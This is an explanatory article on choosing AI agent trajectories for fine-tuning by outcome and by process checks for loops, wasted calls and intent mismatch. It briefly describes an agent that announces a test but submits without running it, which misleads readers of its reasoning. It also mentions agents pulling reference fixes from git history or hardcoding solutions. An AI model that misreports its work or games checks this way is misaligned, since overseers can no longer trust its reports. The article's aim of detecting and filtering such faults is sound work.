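# Filtering agent trajectories for training by task success and by process

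## Recorded agent runs as training data, and the two ways of choosing them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a file editor or a web browser. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model sees the result before choosing the next action. Developers log these loops and train other models on the logs, because a model trained on a few hundred competent attempts at some kind of task tends to get much better at it. The usual way to choose attempts for training is an outcome filter, which keeps an attempt if its final result passes a test or matches a known answer. Newer methods add process checks, which test how the attempt proceeded, whatever its result. The reason for adding them is that an agent can reach a correct result by a wasteful or confused route, and the log contains the route as well as the result.

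### What a run contains

A run, which most papers call a trajectory, is the log of one attempt at a task. Each step has a thought (text in which the model reasons about what to do), an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (whatever the tool returns). This layout goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which proposed that models alternate between reasoning and acting. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the runs of coding agents this way.

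Suppose a small Python library has a function `page_count(items, per_page)`, and a user reports that `page_count(10, 3)` returns 3, although ten items at three to a page need four pages. A coding agent receives the report and the code, and its run goes like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First find the function. | search for `def page_count` | one match, in `paging.py` |
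| 2 | Let me read it. | open `paging.py` | the whole file, including `return items // per_page` |
| 3 | Reproduce the report before changing anything. | run `page_count(10, 3)` | `3` |
| 4 | The division rounds down; it should round up. | change the line to `return -(-items // per_page)` | file saved |
| 5 | Try the reported case again. | run `page_count(10, 3)` | `4` |
| 6 | Run the tests to see whether anything else broke. | run `pytest tests/test_paging.py` | 14 passed |
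| 7 | The fix works, so I can hand it in. | submit | the run ends |

*SWE-Master* (2026) sorts a coding agent's typical tool calls into navigation, editing and execution, and a final call submits the work.

After the agent submits a patch (the changed lines of code), a separate program applies it and runs tests that the agent never saw. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives every step before the last a reward of 0, and the last step a reward of 1 if the patch passes the test suite and 0 if it does not.

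### Training on runs

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains further on chosen examples after its general training. Each update makes the tokens in those examples (the word fragments that models process and produce) a little more probable, given the tokens before them. The model that produced the runs is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student.

When training an agent, each example is the entire log of a run. The history up to step *t* is *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where *o*₀ is the task description, the later *o* terms are observations, and each *a* term is the thought and action at that step. Training raises the student's probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) at every *t* and uses the observations only as input. The student doesn't need to predict what a file contains, because its tools will supply that when it runs on its own. *AgentTuning*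 (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) both computed the loss only on the model's own output.

So the student learns much more than the patch. In the `page_count` run, the repair is one line in step 4, but the student also trains on the search, the decision to reproduce the bug first, the wording of each thought and the choice to stop. The test result decided only whether the run entered the training set. Within that set, a token from a pointless step counts toward the loss in the same way as a token from the repair. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their argument against filtering by result alone on this point in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*. The repair is a small part of the run in real data too. The passing runs that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected in *Training Software Engineering Agents and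 Verifiers with SWE-Gym* averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, while the human fixes in their task collection change about 70 lines of code on average.

The teacher is often a stronger model. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the small open model Llama-2-7B on 500 successful GPT-4 runs that used a search engine to answer questions. Llama's exact-match score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several lookups, rose from 14.8 to 26.2. A model can also be its own teacher. Golubev and colleagues sampled runs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then trained the same model on the ones that passed.

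### Keeping the runs that pass

That procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It involves sampling many runs, discarding those that fail the outcome filter, and fine-tuning on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a standard paradigm for training agents. Golubev and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 7,249 software tasks and kept 6,548 runs, roughly one in eleven. One pass of training on those runs raised the model's resolve rate (the share of benchmark tasks it solves) on SWE-bench Verified from about 11% to about 20%.

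The yield is higher with a strong teacher. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks through each of three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw). The recipe kept only the runs whose results passed every unit test. This left 40,820 runs, about a quarter of the total if each program made one attempt per task.

Filtering by outcome is attractive because tests take few resources, run without supervision, and don't require anyone to read the logs. One known drawback is that it skews the training set toward easy tasks, apart from any effect on the quality of individual runs. Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher in WebShop, a simulated online store, where it succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. The student therefore had nothing to imitate at the start for the other 65%. Further rounds, in which the student trained on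 its own successes, still left about half of those tasks unsolved.

The filter is older than its use on agents. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model writing the reasoning. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on the result with the hint removed. They explicitly assumed that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. This is hard to dispute on average, but any single example may still reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. One of their test sets, CommonsenseQA, offers five choices per question, so reasoning unrelated to the answer would still pass the filter about one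 time in five.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning a year later, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and removed those with a wrong answer. They also removed near-duplicates that used the same equations and solutions with faulty arithmetic in the steps, which a short program can detect. The arithmetic check was a small process check, and it was mostly dropped when the method was applied to agents, probably because a line of arithmetic is much easier to verify than a decision to open a file.

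In the autumn of 2023, Zeng and colleagues applied success filtering to agent tuning. They collected runs, mostly from GPT-4, on six kinds of task, including household simulations, shopping and databases. They kept only runs with full reward, except on one difficult web-navigation set, where they accepted two thirds of the full reward. This left 1,866 runs from a pool of 35,341 task instructions. Pan and colleagues then applied the method to real software repositories, using 491 passing runs from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that their 32-billion-parameter student model resolved rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

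### Faults in runs that pass

An agent's run may have dozens of steps, compared with a few lines for a school mathematics solution, which leaves far more room for mistakes on the way to a correct ending. Process checks look mainly for three faults, and small changes to the `page_count` run can produce each of them without changing the patch.

Suppose that after step 2 the agent opens `paging.py` again, then a third time and a fourth, with nothing changed in between, and only then goes on to step 3. This is a loop, which means the agent repeats the same action, or a near copy of it, without getting new information. Step 5 of the original run also repeats the command of step 3 exactly, but that repeat is good practice because the edit came in between and the output changed from 3 to 4. Pan and colleagues count an agent as stuck when it takes the same action three times in a row, whereas *SWE-Prime*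 (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts even two identical adjacent calls against a run.

Now suppose instead that the agent already has all of `paging.py` in its context, but prints lines 10 to 15 and then searches the file for `per_page`. These tool calls are redundant because they return nothing the agent didn't already have, but they aren't a loop because no call repeats another. Redundant calls are harder to detect than loops, since a checker must compare each call's output with everything the agent had read before it.

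The last fault is an intent mismatch, a step whose action differs from the one stated in the text before it. In this example, the first five steps are unchanged, but the thought in step 6, "Run the tests to see whether anything else broke", is now followed by the action `submit`. The patch happens to be right, so the hidden tests pass. A student trained on this step practises announcing a test and then skipping it. Skipping the test is bad engineering practice, and announcing it anyway would mislead anyone who reads the agent's thoughts to find out what it did.

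All three altered runs end with the same patch as the original, so an outcome filter keeps all four. A run that passes despite a poor process is called a lucky pass. Li and colleagues show two real runs that passed the same task, a repair to the code-highlighting library Pygments. One reaches the fix in 36 steps by reading, diagnosing and planning, while the other takes 73 steps and spends many of them interrupting or killing stalled commands.

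Some of this mess may be instructive. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a search tool that returned a random result half the time. With prompting alone, the model's score fell by 28%. After fine-tuning on GPT-4's runs, it fell by only 5%. They suggest this may be because those runs already contained bad searches and GPT-4's recoveries from them, but they did not test that explanation. If it is right, a process check that removed every untidy run would also remove the examples of recovery.

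### What a filter can do with a faulty run

The bluntest response is to drop the run. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a filter that removed 8,935 runs from a snapshot of 859,176, about 1%. Most were unfinished runs (6,960) or runs with repeated loops that ended in failure (1,959). A run in which the agent loops for a while, recovers and passes its tests would not fall into either group.

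A filter can also rank runs and keep as many of the best as the training budget allows. Zheng and colleagues started from 32,161 passing runs and trained on the best-scoring tenth, choosing within groups of similar issues so that the selection was not dominated by a few kinds of bug. With ranking, the developer does not have to decide which faults should disqualify a run, but some runs with faults can still be selected. In Zheng and colleagues' scoring, an immediate repeat lowers a run's score by a fifth of the maximum, so an otherwise clean run might still be kept.

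The third option, loss masking, works on individual steps. The faulty step stays in the text that the student reads, but the student is not trained to produce it. In the looping version of the example, a developer would mask the three extra openings of `paging.py` and train on everything else, including the step that finally moves on. Golubev and colleagues masked the turns in which their model had issued a badly formatted command. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* extends the idea to failed runs. A manual analysis of 20 such runs classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. By that count, an outcome filter discards many sound steps when it removes failed runs.

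### The benchmarks that recur

Four benchmarks supply most of the scores by which researchers compare the resulting students.

**SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python repositories, which software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. A patch must pass both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that already passed (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard problems, and evidence that the training data of every frontier model it examined included some of the tasks or solutions. This exposure distorts a comparison less when both students started from the same model, since they begin with the same exposure.

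*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from Scale AI, describes a benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. Most outside researchers use the 731 public tasks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in the same post, saying that almost 30% of the benchmark's tests were broken.

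**Terminal-Bench 2.0** has 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task has its own isolated environment, test suite and reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). *FACET* (2026) lists both version 2.0 and the newer version 2.1.

**WebArena** tests agents that work through a browser. It has 812 web-interaction tasks, and the score is the share that the agent completes.

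## How loops, wasted tool calls and intent mismatch are detected

A person reading the three altered `page_count` runs would quickly notice each fault, but nobody reads tens of thousands of logs that way. A process check therefore needs a definition of each fault that a program can apply or, if that isn't possible, a model judge (a language model that reads a run and scores it against written criteria). Researchers use the same terms for these faults but define them differently, so a run can pass one group's loop test and fail another's.

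### Loops

SWE-Prime, the selection method of Zheng and colleagues, uses the simplest loop test. A program compares every tool call with the one immediately before it. If any pair has the same tool name and arguments, the run gets a redundancy score of 0, and otherwise it gets 1. The looping `page_count` run scores 0, while the original scores 1 because its two identical commands, in steps 3 and 5, aren't adjacent.

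This test ignores what the calls returned. An agent that checks on a slow build twice in a row gets a 0 even if the build went from 40% to 70% complete in between. The test also gives the same 0 for one accidental repeat in sixty steps as for thirty. And it misses repeats separated by other calls, which seem to be common. *MEMTRACK* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work across platforms such as Slack and the issue tracker Linear, describes a GPT-5 agent that listed its unread Slack messages at its 11th tool call and again at its 23rd. In another run, the agent fetched the same Linear ticket at its 8th and 25th calls.

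*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop by both the tool call and its result. Each step has a signature *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), where κ(*a*ₜ) is the tool call with differences in spacing and argument order removed, and *o*ₜ is the observation. Step *t* is a looping action if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The observations must match byte for byte, but the earlier step can be any distance back. The rule therefore flags the second look at the Slack messages, provided no new ones had arrived, but not the build check that showed progress. In tests of six models on interactive coding puzzles, runs with at least one looping action failed 59.5% of the time on average, against 33.4% for runs without one. This suggests the rule detects a real problem, although a hard task could cause both the looping and the failure.

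This rule also makes mistakes. Suppose the agent in the `page_count` run tidies a comment after step 6, reruns the tests and gets "14 passed" again. The rule counts this as a loop because the output is the same, but the re-run was good practice because it tested a changed version of the code. In practice, `pytest` also prints the elapsed time, so a difference of a hundredth of a second would keep the rule from flagging the re-run, whether or not it was useful. The rule also counts an agent as looping if it polls a build and twice gets "still running", even if it had nothing to do but wait.

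One solution is to check whether anything changed between the two calls. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) defines a duplicate step as a repeat of highly similar calls without "substantive state change", and treats weak progress, more than repetition itself, as the main sign of the fault. An edit between two test runs is a state change, so the re-run is not a duplicate. This approach seems right, but it is hard to automate fully because a log records the agent's own edits and not what happened on a remote server. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) uses a model judge, Kimi-K2, prompted to count a repeat only if it follows negative feedback and does not advance the task. One of its examples is an agent that keeps opening a drawer after learning that it is empty. A strict reading of this definition would not count the looping `page_count` run, since `paging.py` opened successfully every time.

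*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with the earlier ones, and its return has a similarity of at least 0.9 with an earlier return. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. A search for "annual rainfall Lisbon 2019" followed by one for "annual rainfall Lisbon 2019 mm" shares four tokens out of five, or 0.8, so the second search is a near-duplicate if it returns nearly the same results. But *MEMTRACK* also describes agents that fetch 50 messages from a channel and then 100 from the same channel. If the tokens are the argument names and values, those calls share three out of five, or 0.6, so this rule would miss the second call.

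Ye and colleagues compared this rule with a model judge that labelled 7,964 calls made by one model before and after training. The rule flagged 1,307 of these calls, and the judge labelled 99.8% of those removable, so the rule rarely flags a call that the judge would keep. But it misses many calls that the judge would remove. The untrained model made about 4,100 calls (8.26 per question, over three runs of 165 questions), and the judge labelled 61.0% of them, or about 2,500, removable. Even if all the flagged calls had come from the untrained model, the rule would have found only about half of those 2,500.

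None of these tests specifically checks for cycles, in which an agent alternates between two or more different calls. *ProcCtrlBench* treats the pattern A → B → A → B as a separate fault. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses simple rules to detect three patterns: identical repeats, repeats whose arguments drift systematically, and cycles through several tools. It also classifies rate limits and outages separately and considers them unsuitable for training, because a failed request to a broken service reveals little about the agent's decisions.

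Thresholds depend on what the detector is for. OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents, checks for stuck agents during live runs. According to its *Stuck Detector* page, an agent counts as stuck after four or more identical pairs of action and observation, three or more repeats of an action that ends in an error, or six or more cycles of alternation between two pairs. A false alarm during a live run interrupts an agent that might have recovered, so it makes sense to wait. Someone choosing training data from a surplus of passing runs loses little by discarding a good one, and can reasonably use a test as strict as SWE-Prime's.

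The table shows how three of the rules treat the same cases.

| Case | Zheng and colleagues | Chen, Singh and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an unchanged file twice in a row | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Open it again ten steps later | missed | flagged | flagged |
| Re-run a failing case after an edit, new result | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Re-run passing tests after an edit, identical output | cleared | wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged |
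| Poll a build twice in a row, progress shown | wrongly flagged | cleared | cleared if the outputs differ enough |
| Poll a build twice in a row, "still running" | wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged |
| Fetch 50 messages, then 100 from the same channel | missed | missed | missed |

### Graded penalties for loops and errors

Li and colleagues treat looping as a matter of degree. Their Trajectory Quality Score (TQS) is a number between 0 and 1 that a program computes from the log of a coding run. It is a weighted average of seven components, three of which concern loops and repeated errors. The program sorts each action into one of seven types: think, read a file, write a file, run a shell command, search, submit, and other. It marks a step as an error if the output matches one of a set of patterns, such as a traceback or a missing-file message.

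The Dirty Pattern Indicator (DPI) adds up penalties for four specific faults:

*p* = 0.4 · *early* + 0.4 · *noedit* + min(0.3, 3 · *lp*) + min(0.3, 0.6 · *er*)

DPI = 1 − min(1, *p*)

Here *early* is 1 if the agent stopped early and 0 if not, and *noedit* is 1 if it never made a substantive edit. *lp* is the fraction of the run spent on repeated shell commands, and *er* is the rate at which errors recur. For example, suppose an agent makes a substantive edit and doesn't stop early, and its run has an *lp* of 0.08 and an *er* of 0.5. The loop penalty is 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, the error penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the score is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

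The caps make the penalty level off early. The loop term reaches its maximum of 0.3 at a fraction of 0.10, so an agent that loops for a tenth of its run gets the same loop penalty as one that loops for nine tenths. Because the loop term covers shell commands, an agent that opens `paging.py` four times with a file-reading tool might not be penalized.

Tool transition entropy (TTE) is meant to catch loops of any action type. The program counts how often each type of action follows each other type, which gives a frequency *p*(*i* → *j*) for each of the 7 × 7 = 49 possible transitions, and computes

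TTE = −Σ *p*(*i* → *j*) log₂ *p*(*i* → *j*) / log₂ 49

The score ranges from 0 for an agent that only reads files, and so makes one kind of transition, to 1 for an agent that uses all 49 kinds equally often. The original `page_count` run has six transitions, all different, so its entropy is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 and its score is 2.58 / 5.61 ≈ 0.46.

This component penalizes only long loops, and a short loop can even raise the score. The looping version of the run adds three read-to-read transitions, a kind the original didn't contain, and its score rises slightly, to 0.47. With ten extra openings instead of three, the score falls to 0.34. The component also scores an agent highly for switching erratically between tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other components to distinguish useful variety from aimless switching.

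Post-error diversity (PED) concerns what the agent does right after an error. For each error step that has a successor, the program computes

*d*ₜ = ½ (*change* + *distance*)

where *change* is 1 if the next action has a different type and 0 if it has the same type, and *distance* is one minus the Jaccard similarity of the files touched in the two steps. PED is the average of these values. An agent that responds to an error by repeating the same kind of action on the same files scores 0.

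Often that deserves a 0, but not always. A download that timed out may well succeed on a second attempt. An agent that mistypes an option to `pytest` and then runs the corrected command has fixed its mistake, but it still scores 0 because both actions are shell commands involving the same test file. An irrelevant action can also score higher than a useful one. If `paging.py` crashes when the agent runs it, editing that file scores 0.5, because the action type changed but the file did not, while opening an unrelated README scores 1. The error patterns are also crude, since an agent that reproduces a reported crash before fixing it produces the same traceback as one that has just broken something.

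### Wasted calls that repeat nothing

No loop rule flags the redundant calls in the second altered `page_count` run, because they differ from each other and from the call that first opened the file, and the few lines they return do not closely resemble the whole file.

Ye and colleagues used a model judge to find tool calls that add nothing even though they don't repeat an earlier call. They studied runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require several tools, and describe three kinds of waste. The agent may gather information unrelated to the goal, keep confirming a fact it has already established, or make several calls to fetch what one better call would have. In one run, an agent executed Python three times to find the right field name in a response it had already downloaded. To recognise that as waste, a checker has to understand what the agent was trying to learn, so Ye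 and colleagues used a judge instead of a rule.

They also describe a 20-call run in which the search results at six different steps included a link to a World Bank table with the needed figures. The agent never opened it and ran out of calls without answering. Checking whether each call was necessary can flag the fifteen that led nowhere, but not the agent's failure to open the table, which was the real mistake.

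Judges need a definition of a wasted call too, and the obvious ones rely heavily on hindsight. The prompt in *ET-Agent* (2026) gives a model the question, the correct answer and the run, and defines a redundant call as one whose result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning or "does not contribute to the final answer". By that standard, a search that rules out a wrong explanation is redundant. Read literally, the definition also covers step 6 of the original `page_count` run, because the tests passed, the patch didn't change and the final answer would have been the same without them. The model also gives a single yes or no for the whole run, which doesn't show where the waste is or how much there is.

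### Intent mismatch

TQS checks for intent mismatch with a rule-based score that Li and colleagues call intent-action consistency (IAC). A parser uses a fixed word list to look for one of four intended actions in the thought before each action: reading, editing, running or testing, and searching. The program then compares the intended action type with the type of action taken. IAC is the number of matches divided by the number of thoughts in which the parser found an intention. If the parser finds intentions in 8 of a run's thoughts and 6 match the action that followed, the run scores 6/8 = 0.75.

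IAC excludes thoughts without a recognisable intention. In the `page_count` run, the thought in step 4 is "The division rounds down; it should round up." This explains the edit without announcing it, so a word list may well find no intention in it. An agent that states a plan in only two of a hundred steps could therefore score 1 by following both plans. If a run has no readable intentions, IAC is undefined and does not affect the run's total.

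The rule doesn't test whether the thought is correct. An agent that wrote "The division rounds up; I'll edit it to round down" and then edited the line would get full credit for that step, even if the division actually rounded down and needed to round up. The comparison is also coarse, because any shell command matches a stated intention to run something. An agent that says it will run the full test suite and then runs `ls` would pass.

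False alarms are probably more common than either of these. Across the 38,382 passing runs that Li and colleagues considered for training, IAC averaged 0.57. Even the 36-step repair to Pygments, which they present as a model of good process, scored only 0.67. Many of these mismatches are probably artefacts of the categories, since a strong coding model is unlikely to do something other than what it announced in four steps out of ten. For instance, an agent may announce that it will read a file and then print it with a shell command, which does what it announced but counts as the wrong type of action. If so, IAC is still useful for comparing runs automatically, but a single mismatch is not a good reason to discard a run.

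The "misalignment" signal in *Signals* refers to a misunderstanding between the user and the agent, not a mismatch between the agent's thoughts and actions. The program detects it from rephrasings and corrections in the user's messages.

### How TQS combines its components

The remaining three components measure whether the agent homes in on a solution.

- **Observation entropy collapse (OEC)** starts from the Shannon entropy of the characters in each observation, which is high when many different characters occur about equally often. The program takes a three-step moving average, finds its lowest point in the run, divides that by the mean entropy of the first five observations, and subtracts the result from 1.
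- **Progressive scope narrowing (PSN)** counts the distinct files that the agent touched in each five-step window. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, measures whether that count rises or falls over the second half of the run, and the score is (1 − τ)/2.
- **Solution commitment point (SCP)** is 1 if the first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through the run. Outside that range it is exp(−*d*²/0.08), where *d* is the distance to the nearer end of the range. A run with no successful edit scores 0.

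The total is a weighted mean. If a component is undefined for a run (PED, for example, when the run has no errors), the program leaves it out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights:

TQS = Σ *w*꜀ *s*꜀ / Σ *w*꜀, over the components *c* that are defined

So a run without errors has its weighted sum divided by 0.90 and is not penalized for having no recovery. Li and colleagues exclude runs with fewer than three steps or fewer than four defined components. The table gives the weights and the scores of the two passing Pygments runs.

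| Component | Weight | 36-step run | 73-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation entropy collapse | 0.30 | 0.738 | 0.312 |
| Intent-action consistency | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.561 |
| Progressive scope narrowing | 0.10 | 0.849 | 0.571 |
| Tool transition entropy | 0.10 | 0.572 | 0.405 |
| Post-error diversity | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Dirty Pattern Indicator | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Solution commitment point | 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.528 |
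| **TQS** | | **0.780** | **0.418** |

Li and colleagues set the weights by hand. Changing the weight of OEC, IAC or DPI by 0.05 left at least 93% of the top 1,024 runs in place, so the exact values matter little. The weights are somewhat misleading, however, because a component affects the ranking only to the extent that runs differ on it. TTE has a standard deviation of just 0.038 across the 38,382 runs, compared with 0.232 for PED, which has the same weight. Multiplying each weight by its component's standard deviation gives about 0.035 for OEC, 0.025 for IAC, 0.023 for PED, 0.013 for DPI and 0.004 for TTE. TQS therefore mostly measures how repetitive the outputs become, how often thoughts match actions, and how the agent reacts to errors. DPI and TTE, the two components aimed most directly at loops, have a modest influence on the overall ranking, though DPI can still separate out the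 minority of runs with serious faults.

OEC has the largest weight, which is a little uncomfortable because it is the component furthest from what a programmer would call quality. Character entropy depends on an output's length and format as well as its content. The observation `3` in step 3 of the `page_count` run has zero entropy because it is a single character. A few terse outputs in a row can therefore raise the score, whatever the agent was doing. Li and colleagues point out that an unproductive loop can raise it too, which is one reason they combine OEC with TTE and DPI.

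### Why some candidate measures failed

Li and colleagues tried at least five other measures and dropped them. To choose among candidates, they paired each passing run with a failing run on the same task and counted how often a measure gave the passing run the higher score. They required this rate, the concordance, to exceed the 0.5 expected by chance, and the measure's rank correlation with the number of steps to stay below 0.25 in absolute value. A score that closely tracks length does little more than select short runs, which tend to come from easy tasks.

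The length rule excluded a more ambitious check on intent, whose correlation with length was 0.729. The check measured the overlap in wording between each thought and its action, and between each observation and the next thought. A variant that compared file names instead of words had a concordance of 0.238, meaning it usually scored the failing run higher.

A measure of how often the agent returned to files it had already visited scored 0.479, no better than chance. Apparently, agents that succeed return to files about as often as agents that fail, even though returning looks wasteful. This may be because rereading a file after learning something new is a normal part of debugging.

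Li and colleagues rejected the last measure, the hypothesis-commit ratio, because it made the selected runs too uniform. It gave a run 1 if the balance between exploring and executing shifted toward executing from each third of the run to the next, and 0 otherwise. It satisfied both numerical rules, with a concordance of 0.527 and almost no correlation with length. But when they included it in the score, 99.9% of the top thousand or so runs showed that pattern, so a student trained on them would have seen almost no other way to organise its work. Comparing runs in pairs can't reveal this problem, because it is a property of the selected set as a whole. They therefore also required the selection to keep a variety of behaviour.

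The components that survived had weak concordances, between 0.541 and 0.640, and the combined score reached 0.732. These figures all come from comparing passing runs with failing ones, but TQS is meant to rank passing runs against each other, and a trait associated with failure may not show which of two passing runs is worse. Li and colleagues tested the ranking of passing runs separately, and human readers mostly agreed with it.

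### SWE-Prime's five scores

Zheng and colleagues combine their loop test with four other scores and take the plain average.

- **Workflow** is 1 if the agent inspected the repository before its first edit and ran a test or other check after its last one, and 0 otherwise.
- **Tool reliability** is the run's percentile rank, within the pool, for the share of its tool calls that succeeded.
- **Redundancy** is the test for identical adjacent calls.
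- **Git** is 0 if the agent found part of the reference solution in the repository's history before editing the code, and 1 otherwise.
- **Result** compares the size of the patch with the reference patch. It is the product of two ratios, one for files and one for lines, each capped at 1. A patch that changes two files and eight lines, where the reference changes one file and four lines, gets ½ × ½ = ¼.

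Suppose that the `page_count` run is at the 80th percentile for tool reliability and that its one-line patch is the same size as the reference. The original run scores (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.96. The looping version scores 0.76, but the versions with redundant calls and the intent mismatch still score 0.96, so only the loop is detected. The redundant calls don't lower the score because no two adjacent calls are identical. In the version with the intent mismatch, the agent skips the test suite it announced, but it satisfies the workflow rule by running `page_count(10, 3)` after the edit.

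Zheng and colleagues check for subtler faults in a second stage, in which a language model groups consecutive steps with a common purpose into segments and scores each segment from 0 to 10. They use segments because a single step often contains too little context to show what the agent was attempting. The scores depend on whether the segment contributed to the final fix, whether it shows a learnable pattern of evidence, action and feedback, and whether it contains risky behaviour such as irrelevant exploration or hardcoded solutions. The model is also given the reference patch, which makes it easier to identify the searches that led to the fix but creates the same risk of hindsight as the *ET-Agent* prompt. The learnability criterion is a partial remedy because it instructs the model to consider only the information the agent had at that point.

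### Scoring each turn with a model judge

A judge that understands code can find faults that no structural rule covers. Li and colleagues looked at cases where Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the run with the lower TQS. In one, a repair to the Python type checker mypy, the preferred agent traced a crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line, while the agent with the higher TQS duplicated lookup code and did not fix the cause. In another, two agents applied the same one-line fix. The preferred agent also reproduced the bug, ran the existing test and added new ones, while the other read the code and stopped without confirming that any test passed.

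Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, give the most explicit formula for a judge's score. ClawTrack is a benchmark of 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel. A judge (Claude Opus 4.8) scores every turn of a run from 0 to 1 on goal alignment *g*, efficiency *e*, use of information *i* and verification of results *v*. The score for the turn is

*s* = *g* × (0.40 · *e* + 0.40 · *i* + 0.20 · *v*)

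and the score for the run is the average over its turns. Goal alignment multiplies the rest because efficient work toward the wrong goal is worth little. A turn with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.3 × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.12. With perfect goal alignment, the same turn would get 0.40.

The judge scores each task against its own rubric, which has about 39 items on average and describes the behaviour that earns each level of each score. Human experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, a model wrote the others from those examples, and annotators reviewed them. Loops and wasted calls both lower the efficiency score. In a task to reconcile three files of sales records, for example, an agent that reads all three in one call gets 0.8 to 1.0 for efficiency, one that reads the same file twice gets 0.4 to 0.6, and one that makes five or more redundant computations gets at most 0.2. The judge reads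 the conversation only up to the turn it is scoring, so a reasonable search can't lose marks because of what happened later. When Wu and colleagues had four different models grade the same runs, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.81. The default judge's scores also track human graders' scores closely.

In one published run, an agent had to find a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag. Its six turns scored 0.860, 0.630, 0.066, 0.738, 0.738 and 0.940. In the third turn, the agent fetched an irrelevant page and scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. This lowered the run's average from 0.78 to 0.662, which is still above the 0.65 minimum that Wu and colleagues set for training runs, so their filter would keep the whole run. In a sixty-turn run, one such turn would lower the average by only about 0.01. Averaging suits judging a run as a whole, but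 it hides isolated faults in long runs, where they are hardest to find by other means.

This scheme has no separate score for intent mismatch. In the altered `page_count` run, the agent says it will run a test but submits instead. A judge would probably give that turn a low score for verification, but verification accounts for only a fifth of the weight, so the turn would still get at least 0.80 if the other three scores were perfect. To detect intent mismatch specifically, a developer would have to add a question about it to the rubric, which would not be difficult because the judge already reads both the thought and the action.

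### What the checks cost

Scoring runs with rules is far cheaper than scoring them with a language model. Li and colleagues measured 43 milliseconds per run for TQS on one processor core, or about 3.1 CPU-hours for all 258,134 runs in their source collection. With four worker processes, the job would take about 49 minutes and cost between 10 and 20 cents. They estimated that having GPT-4o score each run from 1 to 5 on planning, grounding, reflection and efficiency would cost about 7 cents per run, based on about 28,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens at $2.50 and $10 per million tokens. Scoring the whole collection this way would cost about $18,600, roughly a hundred thousand times as much as using the rules. The student models they trained on each selection performed similarly.

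Wu and colleagues report that their judge, which scores every turn, uses about 51,000 input and 1,200 output tokens per run. That would cost about 14 cents at the GPT-4o prices above, twice as much as a single score for the whole run. But the agent used about 238,000 input tokens to produce each run, so judging added about a fifth to the input. The expense matters much less to a developer who is paying a strong teacher to generate new runs than to someone who has downloaded a quarter of a million free ones.

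A team can also save money by running the model judge on only part of the pool. Zheng and colleagues first applied their five scores, which need no model judge, to the whole pool, then ran the segment judge on only the 3,200 or so runs they kept. The risk in this order is that a rule may discard a good run for the wrong reason, such as polling a slow build twice, before the judge reads it.

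## Why a model would copy faults from runs that passed

Process checks are worthwhile only if the student model would otherwise learn the faults they remove. The training objective is one reason to expect that it would. But there is also a serious argument that a student needs to see some untidy runs, and the two arguments lead to different predictions.

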